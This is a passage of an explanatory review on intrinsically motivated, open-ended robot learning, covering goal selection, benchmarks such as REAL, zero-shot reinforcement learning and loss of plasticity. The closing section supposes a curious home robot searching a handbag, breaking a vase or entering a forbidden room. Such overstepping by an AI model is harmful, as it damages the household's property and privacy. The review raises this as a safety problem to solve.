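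Oudeyer and Kaplan reply that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can be distinguished by whether the reward depends on what the robot's readings mean. A reward for keeping the battery charged works only if someone has specified which reading is the battery's charge. A reward for learning progress compares predictions with readings, so it would work just as well if the engineers had shuffled the labels. By this test, the box-opening reward that Singh and colleagues' search selected is extrinsic, because someone has to specify which readings mean an open box. The simulated bird's reward for neglected actions is intrinsic, because it only compares the present action with earlier ones.

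Baldassarre distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic rewards by their purpose, mechanism and timing. Extrinsic rewards in a robot measure whether it is meeting its user's goals, and are useful immediately. Intrinsic rewards help it acquire knowledge and skills, typically by measuring changes inside its own controller, and are useful only later. An extrinsic drive such as hunger returns a few hours after a meal, whereas intrinsic curiosity about a drawer disappears once the robot has learned how the drawer works, and returns only if the robot forgets. Barto accepts that the distinction is useful even without a formal definition.

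These replies convincingly defend the word "intrinsic", but the results still depend on the designer. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition also covers a reward for familiarity, equal to 1 divided by the prediction error. That reward would be 50 at the wall, about 3 at the drawer and about 1 at the television, so the robot would face the wall for its whole lifetime. This reward requires no knowledge of the robot's future tasks, but it wouldn't prepare the robot for any of them.

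Designers who reward novelty, surprise or learning progress don't need to know the individual tasks, but they do need to judge what kind of knowledge the tasks will require. A company that expects its robots to handle household objects can put touch sensors in their fingertips and compare their prediction errors over minutes, without knowing which objects a family will ask them to handle.

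## Agents that choose their own goals

Because better predictions don't always bring new skills, many developmental roboticists reward competence instead. The robot sets itself a goal, such as opening a drawer, tries to achieve it and checks whether it succeeded. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

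In their framework, a goal is a pair, g = (z, R). The code z describes the goal in a form that a neural network can take as input, and R is a test of success. If the goal is to have the mug at a certain spot on the worktop, z could be the spot's two coordinates, and R could give 1 when the mug is within 5 cm of it and 0 otherwise. If the goal is a sentence such as "the table is clear", z encodes the sentence and R is a classifier that answers yes or no. The policy chooses an action from the current state and z together, so a single network can learn to put the mug anywhere on the worktop. The agent also needs a rule for choosing which goal to practise. It then repeats this loop:

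1. The robot observes the state of the kitchen.
2. It chooses a goal.
3. It acts on its policy, with that goal as an input, and stores each step in memory.
4. It draws a batch of past steps from memory and replaces some of their goals with outcomes it actually reached.
5. It applies the success tests to the batch, which gives a reward for each step.
6. A reinforcement-learning program uses these rewards to improve the policy.
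7. The robot updates its rule for choosing goals. Some versions also update the goal codes and success tests.

Nobody has to reward the robot while it practises. In most systems, however, designers have written the success tests beforehand.

### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* introduced the method in step 4, now usually called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the robot tries to move the mug to (60, 20), but slides it from (10, 10) through (25, 20) to (45, 35). The attempt gets no reward, but if the program changes the goal to (45, 35), the last move does, and the robot learns how to put a mug there. Since the goal is an input to the policy, what the robot learns also helps it move mugs to nearby spots.

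*GCHR* (2025) gives the choice of new goals for a step at time t as

{φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}

where T is the end of the attempt and φ extracts from a state the features that goals are about, here the mug's position. Every goal in this set is one that the attempt reached, so relabelled attempts always contain some success. With this method, *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) trained a robot arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects using only a success-or-failure reward. The same learning algorithm failed without relabelling. The pick-and-place policy also worked on a physical arm with no further training.

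Relabelling cannot supply outcomes that never happened. If the arm never touches the mug, every attempt ends with the mug where it started, and the robot learns only to leave it alone. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance from the start. If a goal takes five moves and each has a one-in-ten chance of being right, one random attempt in 100,000 will succeed, compared with one in 100 million if it takes eight. Relabelling teaches the robot to repeat outcomes it has reached by accident, and how far it gets beyond them depends partly on which goals it tries next.

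### Choosing what to practise

A common rule is to practise most where success rates are changing fastest, with some random choices mixed in. Let LP be learning progress, measured here as the change in the robot's success rate at a goal. With N goals and a share ε of random choices, the probability of practising goal i is

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP_i| / Σ|LP_j|

Suppose the home-help robot has three goals and makes a fifth of its choices at random, so ε = 0.2.

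| Goal | Learning progress | From random choices | From progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Load the dishwasher | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Assemble the cot | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

The robot still tries the cot about 7 times in every 100 attempts, so it can find out if the cot has become learnable. The rule uses the absolute value of learning progress, |LP|, because robots also forget. If the success rate for towels fell from 95% to 65% while the robot practised other things, |LP| would be 0.30 and the robot would go back to towels.

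Some systems instead choose goals of intermediate difficulty, but Colas and colleagues warn that luck can make a goal look moderately difficult. If the cat comes half the time it is called, whatever the robot does, a robot that looks for 50% success rates will call the cat forever. Its learning progress with the cat is zero on average, but chance can look like progress, as it can with prediction errors. If the robot bases each success rate on 20 attempts, the difference between two rates has a standard deviation of 0.16, which is more than the real progress with the dishwasher.

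A robot can also use its learning progress to choose how it learns. In Nguyen's work, a learner uses it to decide whether to practise alone or ask for a demonstration, and which tutor to ask. A robot that improved faster after one parent's demonstrations than after the other's would ask that parent more often. Nguyen reports that such learners need fewer demonstrations and cope better with poor tutors.

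*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) tested the rule on a simulated arm with two cubes in front of it. The arm had four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube to a spot, placing a cube at a point in the air or on the table, and stacking the cubes. The program used learning progress to choose a kind of goal, then picked a target at random. In the five runs the paper plots, the arm always learned to reach first and push second, but the order of the other two varied.

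The researchers then added up to seven kinds of goal that the arm could never achieve, such as pushing moving cubes that were out of reach. With all seven, an agent that chooses at random spends only 4/11, or 36%, of its attempts on achievable goals. CURIOUS made 40% of its choices at random, so with perfect estimates of progress it would spend 0.6 + 0.4 × 4/11, or about 75%, of its attempts on achievable goals. Its advantage over random choice grew as the researchers added impossible goals.

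In another experiment, they shifted the arm's perception of one cube by 0.05 units partway through training, the largest error the success test allowed. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for random choice. This is good evidence that the rule directs practice where it is useful, though a physical robot could not make that many attempts.

### Tracking progress on thousands of goals

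CURIOUS had few enough kinds of goal to keep a separate record for each. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on 25,000 goals for 500,000 episodes. The agent averaged 20 attempts per goal, too few to measure progress on each one separately. Designers can group similar goals and measure progress for each group, but they have to know which goals are similar.

MAGELLAN uses a language model to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal stated in words. It learns from the agent's recent successes and failures, and it keeps older versions of itself. The estimated progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the current prediction and an older one:

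|C_now(g) − C_old(g)|

The model represents similar goals in similar ways, so each attempt also changes its predictions for related goals. If the robot learns to fold a hand towel, its predicted success with a bath towel rises too.

The test took place in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. The agent, a small language model, could pick things up, grow plants with water, and grow herbivores and then carnivores by feeding them. Of the goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something essential. Only 0.1%, or 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore.

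With MAGELLAN, the agent reached at least 90% success on all four kinds of possible goal. Neither an agent that chose goals at random nor one that kept a separate record for each goal did so. An agent that used groups of goals defined by experts learned even faster, because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one of the five groups. When it chose a group at random, it got a possible goal four times in five, whereas MAGELLAN got one only a fifth of the time when it chose at random.

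MAGELLAN also made useful predictions for goals outside the training set. Its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate records. For carnivores, which the agent had learned least well, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.30.

Similar wording is only a rough guide to which skills are related. Folding a towel and folding a deckchair sound alike but require different movements. MAGELLAN can partly correct for this because it adjusts the language model as results come in, and it did poorly when the researchers kept the model fixed. But it was tested in a text world, where there are no movements to learn, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their results to real-world settings.

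### Where the goals come from

MAGELLAN chooses among goals but does not invent any. In the simplest systems, designers supply a fixed goal space, such as every point on the worktop, so the agent cannot choose a goal like getting a mug clean. Designers usually also supply the test for whether the agent has reached its goal. Of the 27 systems that Colas and colleagues classified, 21 used tests that people had written in advance, and six learned their own.

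A robot can also learn a goal space from images. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), a robot arm first moves at random while a network learns to compress the camera's pictures into short codes. The robot then uses such codes as goals, and its reward depends on how close the current picture's code is to the goal. As the robot improves, it reaches scenes that the network never saw in training, and their codes can be arbitrary, so the network has to keep learning from new pictures.

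More generally, Colas and colleagues argue that goals generated from past experience stay within the range of that experience. If every picture shows the mug on the worktop, the robot will imagine the mug elsewhere on the worktop but not in the dishwasher.

Language makes it easier for agents to go beyond past experience, because they can recombine words. The IMAGINE agent in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) starts with no goals. After each attempt, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved. The agent adds these descriptions to its goals and uses them to learn how to test for success. It then swaps words between sentences to make new goals. From "put the mug on the shelf", "put the mug in the dishwasher" and "put the towel on the shelf", a household robot could generate "put the towel in the dishwasher". This goal also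 shows the weakness of the method, since a sentence can be grammatical and still describe a bad goal.

A robot can also learn to carry out commands it has never practised. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained ten simulated robots on 60 of the 180 commands that could be formed from a small vocabulary. They averaged 85.1% success on the other 120. The robots could not add words, so they were still limited to those 180 commands.

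### Language models as sources of goals

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues argue in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) that agents learning in isolation cannot be expected to find the goals people care about, because people learn most of their goals from each other. Their agent, LMA3, uses ChatGPT as a rough substitute for other people. It practises in a text-only kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. After each attempt, ChatGPT describes up to ten things the agent has achieved, and these become goals. ChatGPT also judges whether the agent succeeds, and later proposes harder goals by combining two to four that the agent has already reached, such as slicing a potato and then frying it.

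LMA3 learned a wide range of skills without any handwritten goals or success tests. But every attempt started in the same kitchen, and the researchers did not set out to test whether the skills would work in another one. One language model also both proposes the goals and judges success, so nothing would correct it if it wrongly judged that a potato had been fried.

*Voyager* is a better-known example of the approach. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes how *Voyager* explores the video game Minecraft. A language model proposes what to try next, and *Voyager* saves the programs that work to reuse later.

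Language models may be worse at choosing which goals to practise than at proposing them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. The game had six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients, and some recipes gave clues to others. Players chose any potion to work on in each of 144 turns, then took a surprise test on all six and two new ones. People explored and learned gradually, each in their own way. Most models either kept making one potion they had solved or did surprisingly badly, and different runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as the students in the original study would, helped only a little.

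The five models date from 2025 or earlier, though Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the newer GPT-5.4. Players also weren't asked to learn every recipe, so repeating a solved potion was a reasonable way to keep succeeding. But a household robot that did the same would keep folding one towel instead of learning other tasks. The result is a reason to use a measure of learning progress to choose among the goals that a language model proposes, as MAGELLAN's method would allow.

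### Discovering goals and putting them in order

H-GRAIL is a robot control program that starts with no goals and has no language model to suggest any. *H-GRAIL* (Baldassarre and Santucci, 2025) presents the program as a way to combine abilities that earlier systems usually handled separately. When the camera image changes, for example because a button lights up, the program stores the new image as a goal. It later tests for success by comparing the current camera image with the stored one.

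Many goals depend on others. The home-help robot must open a closed cupboard before it can take out the colander. If it has already mastered opening the cupboard, its learning progress on that goal is zero, and a rule based only on progress will rarely choose it. *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Interdependent Tasks* (2019) solves this by giving each goal credit for the progress it makes possible later. If progress with the colander is 0.30 and the discount factor is 0.9, opening the cupboard has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, so the robot is more likely to choose it.

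H-GRAIL handles the problem by making decisions at four levels:

- The top level decides whether to look for new goals or practise known ones, depending on how much progress the robot is making.
- The next level chooses a goal to practise, or a starting situation from which to explore. It prefers situations that have led to discoveries before.
- A third level learns which other goals the robot must reach first, and in what order.
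- The lowest level moves the arm.

If the family fits a child lock to the cupboard, the robot starts failing to get the colander. The third level responds to the lower success rate by trying other sequences, and may find one that begins with opening the lock. *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Tasks with Non-Stationary Interdependencies* (2022) tested this part of the design with a robot that pressed buttons whose dependencies changed during learning.

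Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025), in *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, tested the whole design on a real robot arm at a table. The robot had six goals to discover: pressing each of three buttons, grasping a red cylinder, and putting the cylinder in each of two boxes. Each of the ten runs lasted 1,500 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers removed one button and added a box, which changed what the robot could do and in what order.

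H-GRAIL discovered and learned the goals faster than two simpler versions of itself, and adapted better to the change. One version found new goals only by accident, and the other explored deliberately but couldn't choose where to start. The advantage was clearest for putting the cylinder in a box, which the robot can discover only after it has learned to grasp the cylinder. This is good evidence that a robot should use its existing skills to look for new goals, but weaker evidence that H-GRAIL would outperform a quite different design, since it was compared only with simpler versions of itself.

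The designers also decided a good deal in advance. The arm's policies received the distance to each object, the state of each button and a signal for whether the gripper was holding something, so the robot didn't have to work out which things on the table mattered. Only visible changes could become goals, which would rule out goals such as warm milk or a quiet washing machine.

### Whether the repertoire keeps growing

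Sigaud and colleagues point out that an agent can choose its own goals and still keep choosing from the same limited set, so these agents are not necessarily the open-ended learners their supporters describe. They suggest plotting the total number of new goals an agent has discovered or mastered over its life. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it levels off.

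By this test, H-GRAIL's curve must level off at six goals, because the table held nothing else to discover. In Little-Zoo, the limit was 25,000. The curve for CURIOUS stops at four if the observer counts kinds of goal, but never levels off if each target position counts as a new goal. LMA3 can use any sentence as a goal, and it had at least 30 possible actions at most of its 25 steps. The number of possible action sequences is therefore enormous, though an observer may stop finding potato recipes new long before the agent runs out of them.

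The test is also hard to apply to a robot with a finite life. Suppose one robot masters 40 new goals in its first month, and each month after that it masters half as many as the month before. Another masters 40/n new goals in month n, which gives 40, then 20, then about 13, then 10.

| Total goals mastered after | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
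| Robot that halves each month | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Robot that masters 40/n in month n | 40 | 60 | 73 | 83 | No limit |

After two months the robots are identical, and after three months they differ by only about three goals. Ordinary variation between homes could easily hide a difference that small.

Language models greatly widen the range of goals an agent can choose, but they don't remove the designer's influence. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) observes that an agent's self-chosen goals always depend on its program and its written instructions, however vague. The paper aims only for agents whose behaviour appears unbounded from outside. This is a sensible aim for household robots too, since a family will care whether the robot keeps learning useful things for ten years, not whether it could do so forever.

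An agent that only learns to reach goals within a space its designers defined can also be very useful, because a space such as "any object in any place" covers many chores. The experiments support this more modest claim fairly well, but none shows an agent that keeps adding new kinds of goals in a real home.

The robot could also get new kinds of goals from people. Sigaud and colleagues expect open-ended learning to be easier for teachable agents, because other people supply goals the agent would never have discovered. Each time a family asks for something new, the robot could add the request to the goals it practises. It would still need a way to tell which of its other goals matter to the family, and *From Language to Drives* (2026) describes the link between people's stated purposes and self-directed learning as largely unresolved.

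## Preparing for tasks not yet set, and measuring it

A robot that has practised its own goals for months is not necessarily better at what the family asks for next. Researchers check this with a two-phase test. In the first phase, the robot explores for a long time with no task and no reward from outside. In the second, testers give it tasks that it has not seen before and score the results. Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, call these the intrinsic and extrinsic phases, and set the robot an objective that amounts to

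θ* = arg max over θ of E[R(g)], with g ~ τ and a ~ π(a | s, g, θ)

- θ is everything the robot learns in the first phase, such as the weights of its networks.
- g is a goal from the second phase.
- τ is the task distribution, from which the testers draw the goals.
- π is the policy, which picks an action a given the state s, the goal g and what the robot has learned.
- R(g) is the total reward the robot earns on that goal, and E[R(g)] is its average over goals and chance events.

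The robot has to learn θ before it sees any of the goals, so it can't calculate the average it is supposed to maximise. It needs a substitute to guide its exploration, such as surprise or progress on goals it sets itself. What it learns can still be useful later because the objects and the laws of physics stay the same.

The score also depends on τ. Suppose one robot scores 0.5 on every task, while another scores 0.9 on kitchen tasks and 0.1 on everything else.

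| Share of tasks in the kitchen | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Neither robot is better in general. The designers no longer need a task distribution to train the robot, but whoever writes the test still has to choose one. If a family's requests differ from the test's tasks, the robot may do worse for them than it did on the test. With a separate score for each kind of task, a family could calculate an average that fits its own requests. Scores are also less precise when the test has fewer tasks. If a robot would succeed at half of all possible tasks, its score on 50 pass-or-fail tasks will fall outside the range from 0.36 to 0.64 about one time in twenty.

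### The REAL competition

The Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning competition, or REAL, turned the two-phase test into a public contest. It reached its third edition with Baldassarre, Montella and colleagues' *REAL 2021*. Teams program a simulated arm with seven joints, a gripper and a camera above it. The arm faces a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. According to *Welcome to the REAL Robots 2020 competition!*, the arm first runs on its own for 15 million time steps, just under 21 hours of simulated time. It then receives 50 goals, each a picture of where the objects should be, and has 50 seconds for each goal.

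An object scores 1 if it ends up exactly on target, 0.5 if it is 5 cm away and 0.25 if it is 10 cm away. The score for a goal is the sum of its objects' scores, and the final score is the average over the 50 goals.

The teams knew roughly what the test would involve, so the rules had to keep them from passing this knowledge to the robot. On AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, an organiser explained that teams could not reward the arm for bringing its gripper close to the cube, because that would reveal that the cube would matter. They could use a general reward for surprise, since it would apply to any task. They could not program the robot to look for the red cube, but they could train a network to compress all its pictures, even though the resulting codes usually reflect the cube's position. The organisers made one exception and let teams crop the empty edges of the picture.

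*REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first edition, in 2019, attracted 75 subscribers and six finalists. After the first round, the organisers announced in *Round 1 Completed* that the best score was 0.235, earned by programs that stood still. An arm that moved at random scored about 0.100, because many goals left objects near where they started and random pushes made things worse. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page lists two teams with 0.235 and identical scores on each kind of goal, so both probably submitted programs that stood still. A household robot that never moved would also leave most of the house as the family wanted it, so any test of this sort should report the score for doing nothing.

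Cartoni, Montella and colleagues then built their own programs, also called REAL-X, which work in four steps:

1. The arm tries about 15,000 actions. For each, the program stores a picture from before, the action and a picture from after.
2. A network learns to compress the pictures into short codes.
3. When a goal arrives, the program looks for a chain of up to ten stored actions that leads from the present picture to the goal.
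4. If it finds none, it relaxes its standard for treating two pictures as the same, and searches again.

The table shows scores with a single object, for which the maximum is 1. With "selective exploration", the program also learned to predict which actions would change the picture and preferred those.

| How the arm moves | Random actions in the test | REAL-X, random exploration | REAL-X, selective exploration |
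|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made pushing movement | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Direct control of the joints | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

These figures can't be compared with those from 2019, when random movement scored much higher. The pushing movement works only along the table, which put half of the 50 goals out of reach. If the best program scored nothing on those, it averaged about 0.47 on the rest, the score it would get by leaving the object a little over 5 cm from its target each time. With two objects, the program that explored at random scored only 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

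Selective exploration raised the share of pushes that hit the object from about one in six to about half, but the score hardly changed. The program that explored at random learned most of what it could from its first 2,000 actions, and its score levelled off after about 8,000. More pushes of the same kind did not help, because the arm lacked other kinds of action, such as putting an object on the shelf. A designer who only counted hits in the first phase would have concluded that the robot was much better prepared.

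### One representation for every reward

REAL-X has to search for a plan each time, and its goals are all pictures. Zero-shot reinforcement learning methods are meant to prepare an agent for any reward function. The agent explores without a reward and, once given one, can act on it without further training.

An agent can prepare for a task before its reward is set because the value of an action depends on two things the agent can learn separately: how often it will visit each state afterwards, with later visits discounted, and the reward in each state. Once it has learned to predict its visits, it can calculate the action's value under any new reward by multiplying the predicted visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results.

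Successor features apply this to a short list of quantities that designers choose in advance. Suppose the home-help robot has learned two ways of washing up, and expects these discounted totals from each:

| Method | Plates washed | Splashes on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 5 |
| Careful | 6 | 1 |

For a family that values each plate at 1 and each splash at −0.2, the fast method (8 plates, 5 splashes) is worth 7 and the careful one (6 plates, 1 splash) is worth 5.8. For a family with a parquet floor that values a splash at −1, they are worth 3 and 5, so the robot should switch to the careful method, which it can do without washing another plate. But if a family wants the washing-up done quietly, the robot has no prediction to use, because nobody included noise in the list of things it predicts.

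Forward-backward representations learn the list from experience. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-BFM*, a report on a humanoid robot, give the approximation as

expected visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

B turns each possible future state s′ into a short code. F does the same for the present state s, an action a and the policy that the agent will follow afterwards, which has a code z of its own. The dot means that the agent multiplies the two codes number by number and adds up the results, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the agent's stored experience. When a reward r arrives, the agent calculates

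z_r = the average of B(s) × r(s) over stored states

and then always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r)·z_r.

Suppose the robot has stored just four states of a mug. One family wants mugs in the dishwasher, while another prefers them on the shelf but gives half credit for the dishwasher.

| Where the mug is | Code B | First family's reward | Second family's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dishwasher | (4, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
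| On the shelf | (0, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| On the table | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| On the floor | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the four states gives z = (1, 0) for the first family and (0.5, 1) for the second. Let F be (2, 0.5) for carrying the mug towards the dishwasher and (0.5, 2) for carrying it towards the shelf, ignoring that F also depends on z. For the first family, the two actions are worth 2 and 0.5, so the robot heads for the dishwasher. For the second, they are worth 1.5 and 2.25, so it heads for the shelf.

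*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this method can in theory represent any reward function, whereas successor features depend on the designers' list. In practice the codes have a limited length. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method is guaranteed to give an optimal policy only if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features and the approximation is exact. If a clean mug on the shelf and a dirty one both have the code (0, 4), the robot cannot act on a reward that distinguishes them. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) adds that the method is generally suboptimal for objectives that are not sums of rewards. In one of its examples, the method may not find the best policy, which is to choose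 evenly at random.

With short codes, many rewards have to share one policy, and the best way to group them depends on which rewards are likely. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) observes that researchers score these methods by their average performance over test tasks but usually can't train for that average, because they don't know the task distribution. He proves that, for a given list of features, successor features are the best choice on average if the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other state. Such rewards would be odd, since moving a mug by a millimetre could turn a good result into a terrible one. Ollivier also shows how to train for smoother rewards, for a few scattered goals, or for a mixture of all these, and argues that a mixture has the best chance of covering the real tasks.

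A mixture is sensible when designers know nothing about the tasks, but it gives the position of dust behind the fridge as much weight as the position of the plates. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that open-ended robots can waste time on things their users don't want. Ollivier also proved that the best policy for a code maximises the average of the rewards that share that code. As in the varnished floor example, planning for an average ignores how bad the worst possibility is.

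These methods have recently begun to work on real robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) controls a Unitree G1 humanoid, which can pursue a new reward, reach a pose or copy a movement without retraining. Han and colleagues extended the approach to objects by including a box and the robot's contact with it in the state. Their robot carries, pushes and kicks boxes with a single policy. It succeeded at carrying 94.3% of the time under normal conditions and 89.3% of the time after falls, where a planning-based method succeeded 1.3% of the time.

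This is impressive evidence that one network can contain several skills and recover when they go wrong, but weak evidence about how it would handle tasks nobody foresaw. The training data included people's movements for carrying, pushing and kicking boxes, and the engineers divided each task into phases and wrote a reward for each one. A language model could perhaps write such rewards from a family's request, and the robot could act on them immediately, whereas Eureka has to train a new policy. But then there would be no training period in which anyone could notice that the reward was wrong.

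### Building up a library of skills

An agent can also prepare by inventing rewards and learning a separate policy for each. In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, each time Meier and Mujika's agent learned to earn the current reward, it acted at random for a while. A network then learned a new reward function that was high in the states the agent had reached while acting at random and low in those it already knew how to reach. In a maze where a random explorer would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts to reach the far corner, the agent got there after about 40 rewards. In simulated bodies, it learned to do front flips and hop on one leg. These skills are difficult, but the method does not favour skills that anyone will need.

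Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, a study from Google DeepMind, use language models to invent the rewards and keep a whole population of them:

1. The system trains a policy for each new reward program.
2. It scores every policy under every reward in the population.
3. It keeps a reward and its policy only if no other policy does better on that reward and the policy also beats random actions.
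4. A language model called the Planner studies the scores, chooses which surviving rewards to build on and describes what should change.
5. A language model called the Mutator writes the new reward programs, and the cycle starts again.

The home-help robot might have these scores after step 2:

| Policy trained for | Stacking plates | Stacking bowls | Sorting cutlery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking plates | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
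| Stacking bowls | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sorting cutlery | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The system would drop the reward for bowls and its policy, because the policy for plates stacks bowls better. Comparing the rows also shows how much the policies differ in what they can do. Comparing the reward programs would not show this, because two very different programs can lead to the same behaviour.

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions. Direct Mutation has no Planner, and Independent Generation writes each reward without building on earlier ones. Averaged over four simulated environments, the final Habitats policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those from Direct Mutation and 2.5 times as diverse as those from Independent Generation.

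To test whether this diversity was useful, they ran a two-phase experiment in one of the environments, where an agent draws, plays, retrieves and discards cards. They chose ten tasks before the search began and kept them out of it. After the search, they took 15 policies at random from each method's survivors and froze them. For each task, a new controller then learned which of the 15 should act at each step. It competed against a policy trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 episodes. The table gives the controller's win rate, counting a tie as half a win.

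| Controller's training episodes | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 2,000 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 5,000 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 0.617 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 20,000 | 0.617 | 0.567 | 0.467 |

With the Habitats library, the controller did better after 10,000 episodes than its opponent after 20,000. The figure of 0.617 may make the margin look larger than it is, because both sides scored 10 on five of the ten tasks. The library was clearly better at making cards add up to a target and at placing a card between two matching ones. It was clearly worse at collecting a triplet and a pair, averaging 7.76 against 10. Direct Mutation was slightly ahead at 5,000 episodes, so the Planner's benefit appeared only with longer training.

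The held-out tasks also resembled rewards that the language models had generated during the search. The tasks included playing cards in ascending order, matching three cards and making a "sandwich" of two equal cards around a third. The models had generated rewards for three cards in ascending order, three equal cards and a sandwich. They had no information about the test, but language models and people come up with similar things to do with cards. This overlap would help a household robot, because a language model is likely to propose many of the same chores as a family would. It would help less with an appliance invented after the model's training.

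Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four simulated environments and three runs of each method, and that the comparison does not count the episodes needed to create the library. If creating it took a million episodes and it saved 10,000 on each new task, the savings would match that million only after 100 new tasks. A home-help robot that gets ten requests a day could reach that number quickly if enough of the requests were new tasks.

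### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The policies in a frozen library can't get worse or improve. A robot that keeps learning for ten years may forget old skills or become worse at learning new ones (loss of plasticity). *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) requires a lifelong agent to avoid both problems, to learn things before any reward makes them useful, and to apply them later in the same continuing life. A single exploration phase followed by a single test can't measure all this.

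A lifetime test could teach the robot one task after another, with 100 attempts at each, and retest the earlier tasks every time. The robot's success rates might look like this:

| Tested after learning | Folding towels | Descaling the kettle | Assembling the cot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 0.90 | – | – |
| Descaling the kettle | 0.70 | 0.80 | – |
| Assembling the cot | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

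The robot has forgotten some of what it learned. Its success rate has fallen by 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 with towels and by 0.05 with the kettle. Its 0.50 for the cot is harder to interpret, because cots may be difficult for any robot. To check, the testers would have to give a new robot the same 100 attempts. If the new robot reached 0.80, the old one would have lost some of its ability to learn, even though it had more experience. The average of the last row, 0.58, would not reveal either problem.

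Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) that networks trained by standard methods gradually got worse at learning over long sequences of tasks, until they did no better than shallow networks. Continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values prevented this. Years of practice could therefore leave a household robot less able to learn the next chore, unless its designers use a remedy like this.

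Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a common algorithm in which the agent explores by adding random variation to its movements. They found that the amount of variation significantly affected how much learning ability the agent lost. A designer who chooses this amount based on what a robot discovers in its first month may therefore also change how well it learns in its fifth year.

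An agent can also store what it learns outside its network, as notes or programs. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measures how efficiently agents turn experience into lasting improvement on held-out tasks. Agents that reused what they had saved tended to improve more, but reuse did not guarantee success, since an agent can save something useless, fail to find it again or apply it badly. Agents that improved on the kind of task they had practised did not always improve on harder ones. A lifetime test should therefore keep adding new tasks, including harder ones.

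## Keeping self-directed learning useful and safe for people

A robot can keep learning for years without learning much that its household needs. If the home-help robot is left alone with a reward for learning progress, it might spend weeks studying the rattle of the window blinds because its predictions of the rattle keep improving. It might also do damage, for example by searching a closed handbag for unfamiliar objects or breaking a vase because the noise is surprising.

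Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, trace problems with both usefulness and safety to how much a robot can learn outside the laboratory. Most open-ended robots have learned in simple laboratories, where there is so little to learn that their skills will probably match whatever a user asks for later. A home offers practically unlimited things to learn, so a robot guided only by intrinsic motivation may learn a little about everything and too little about what its users want. While exploring, it may also search a personal bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room.

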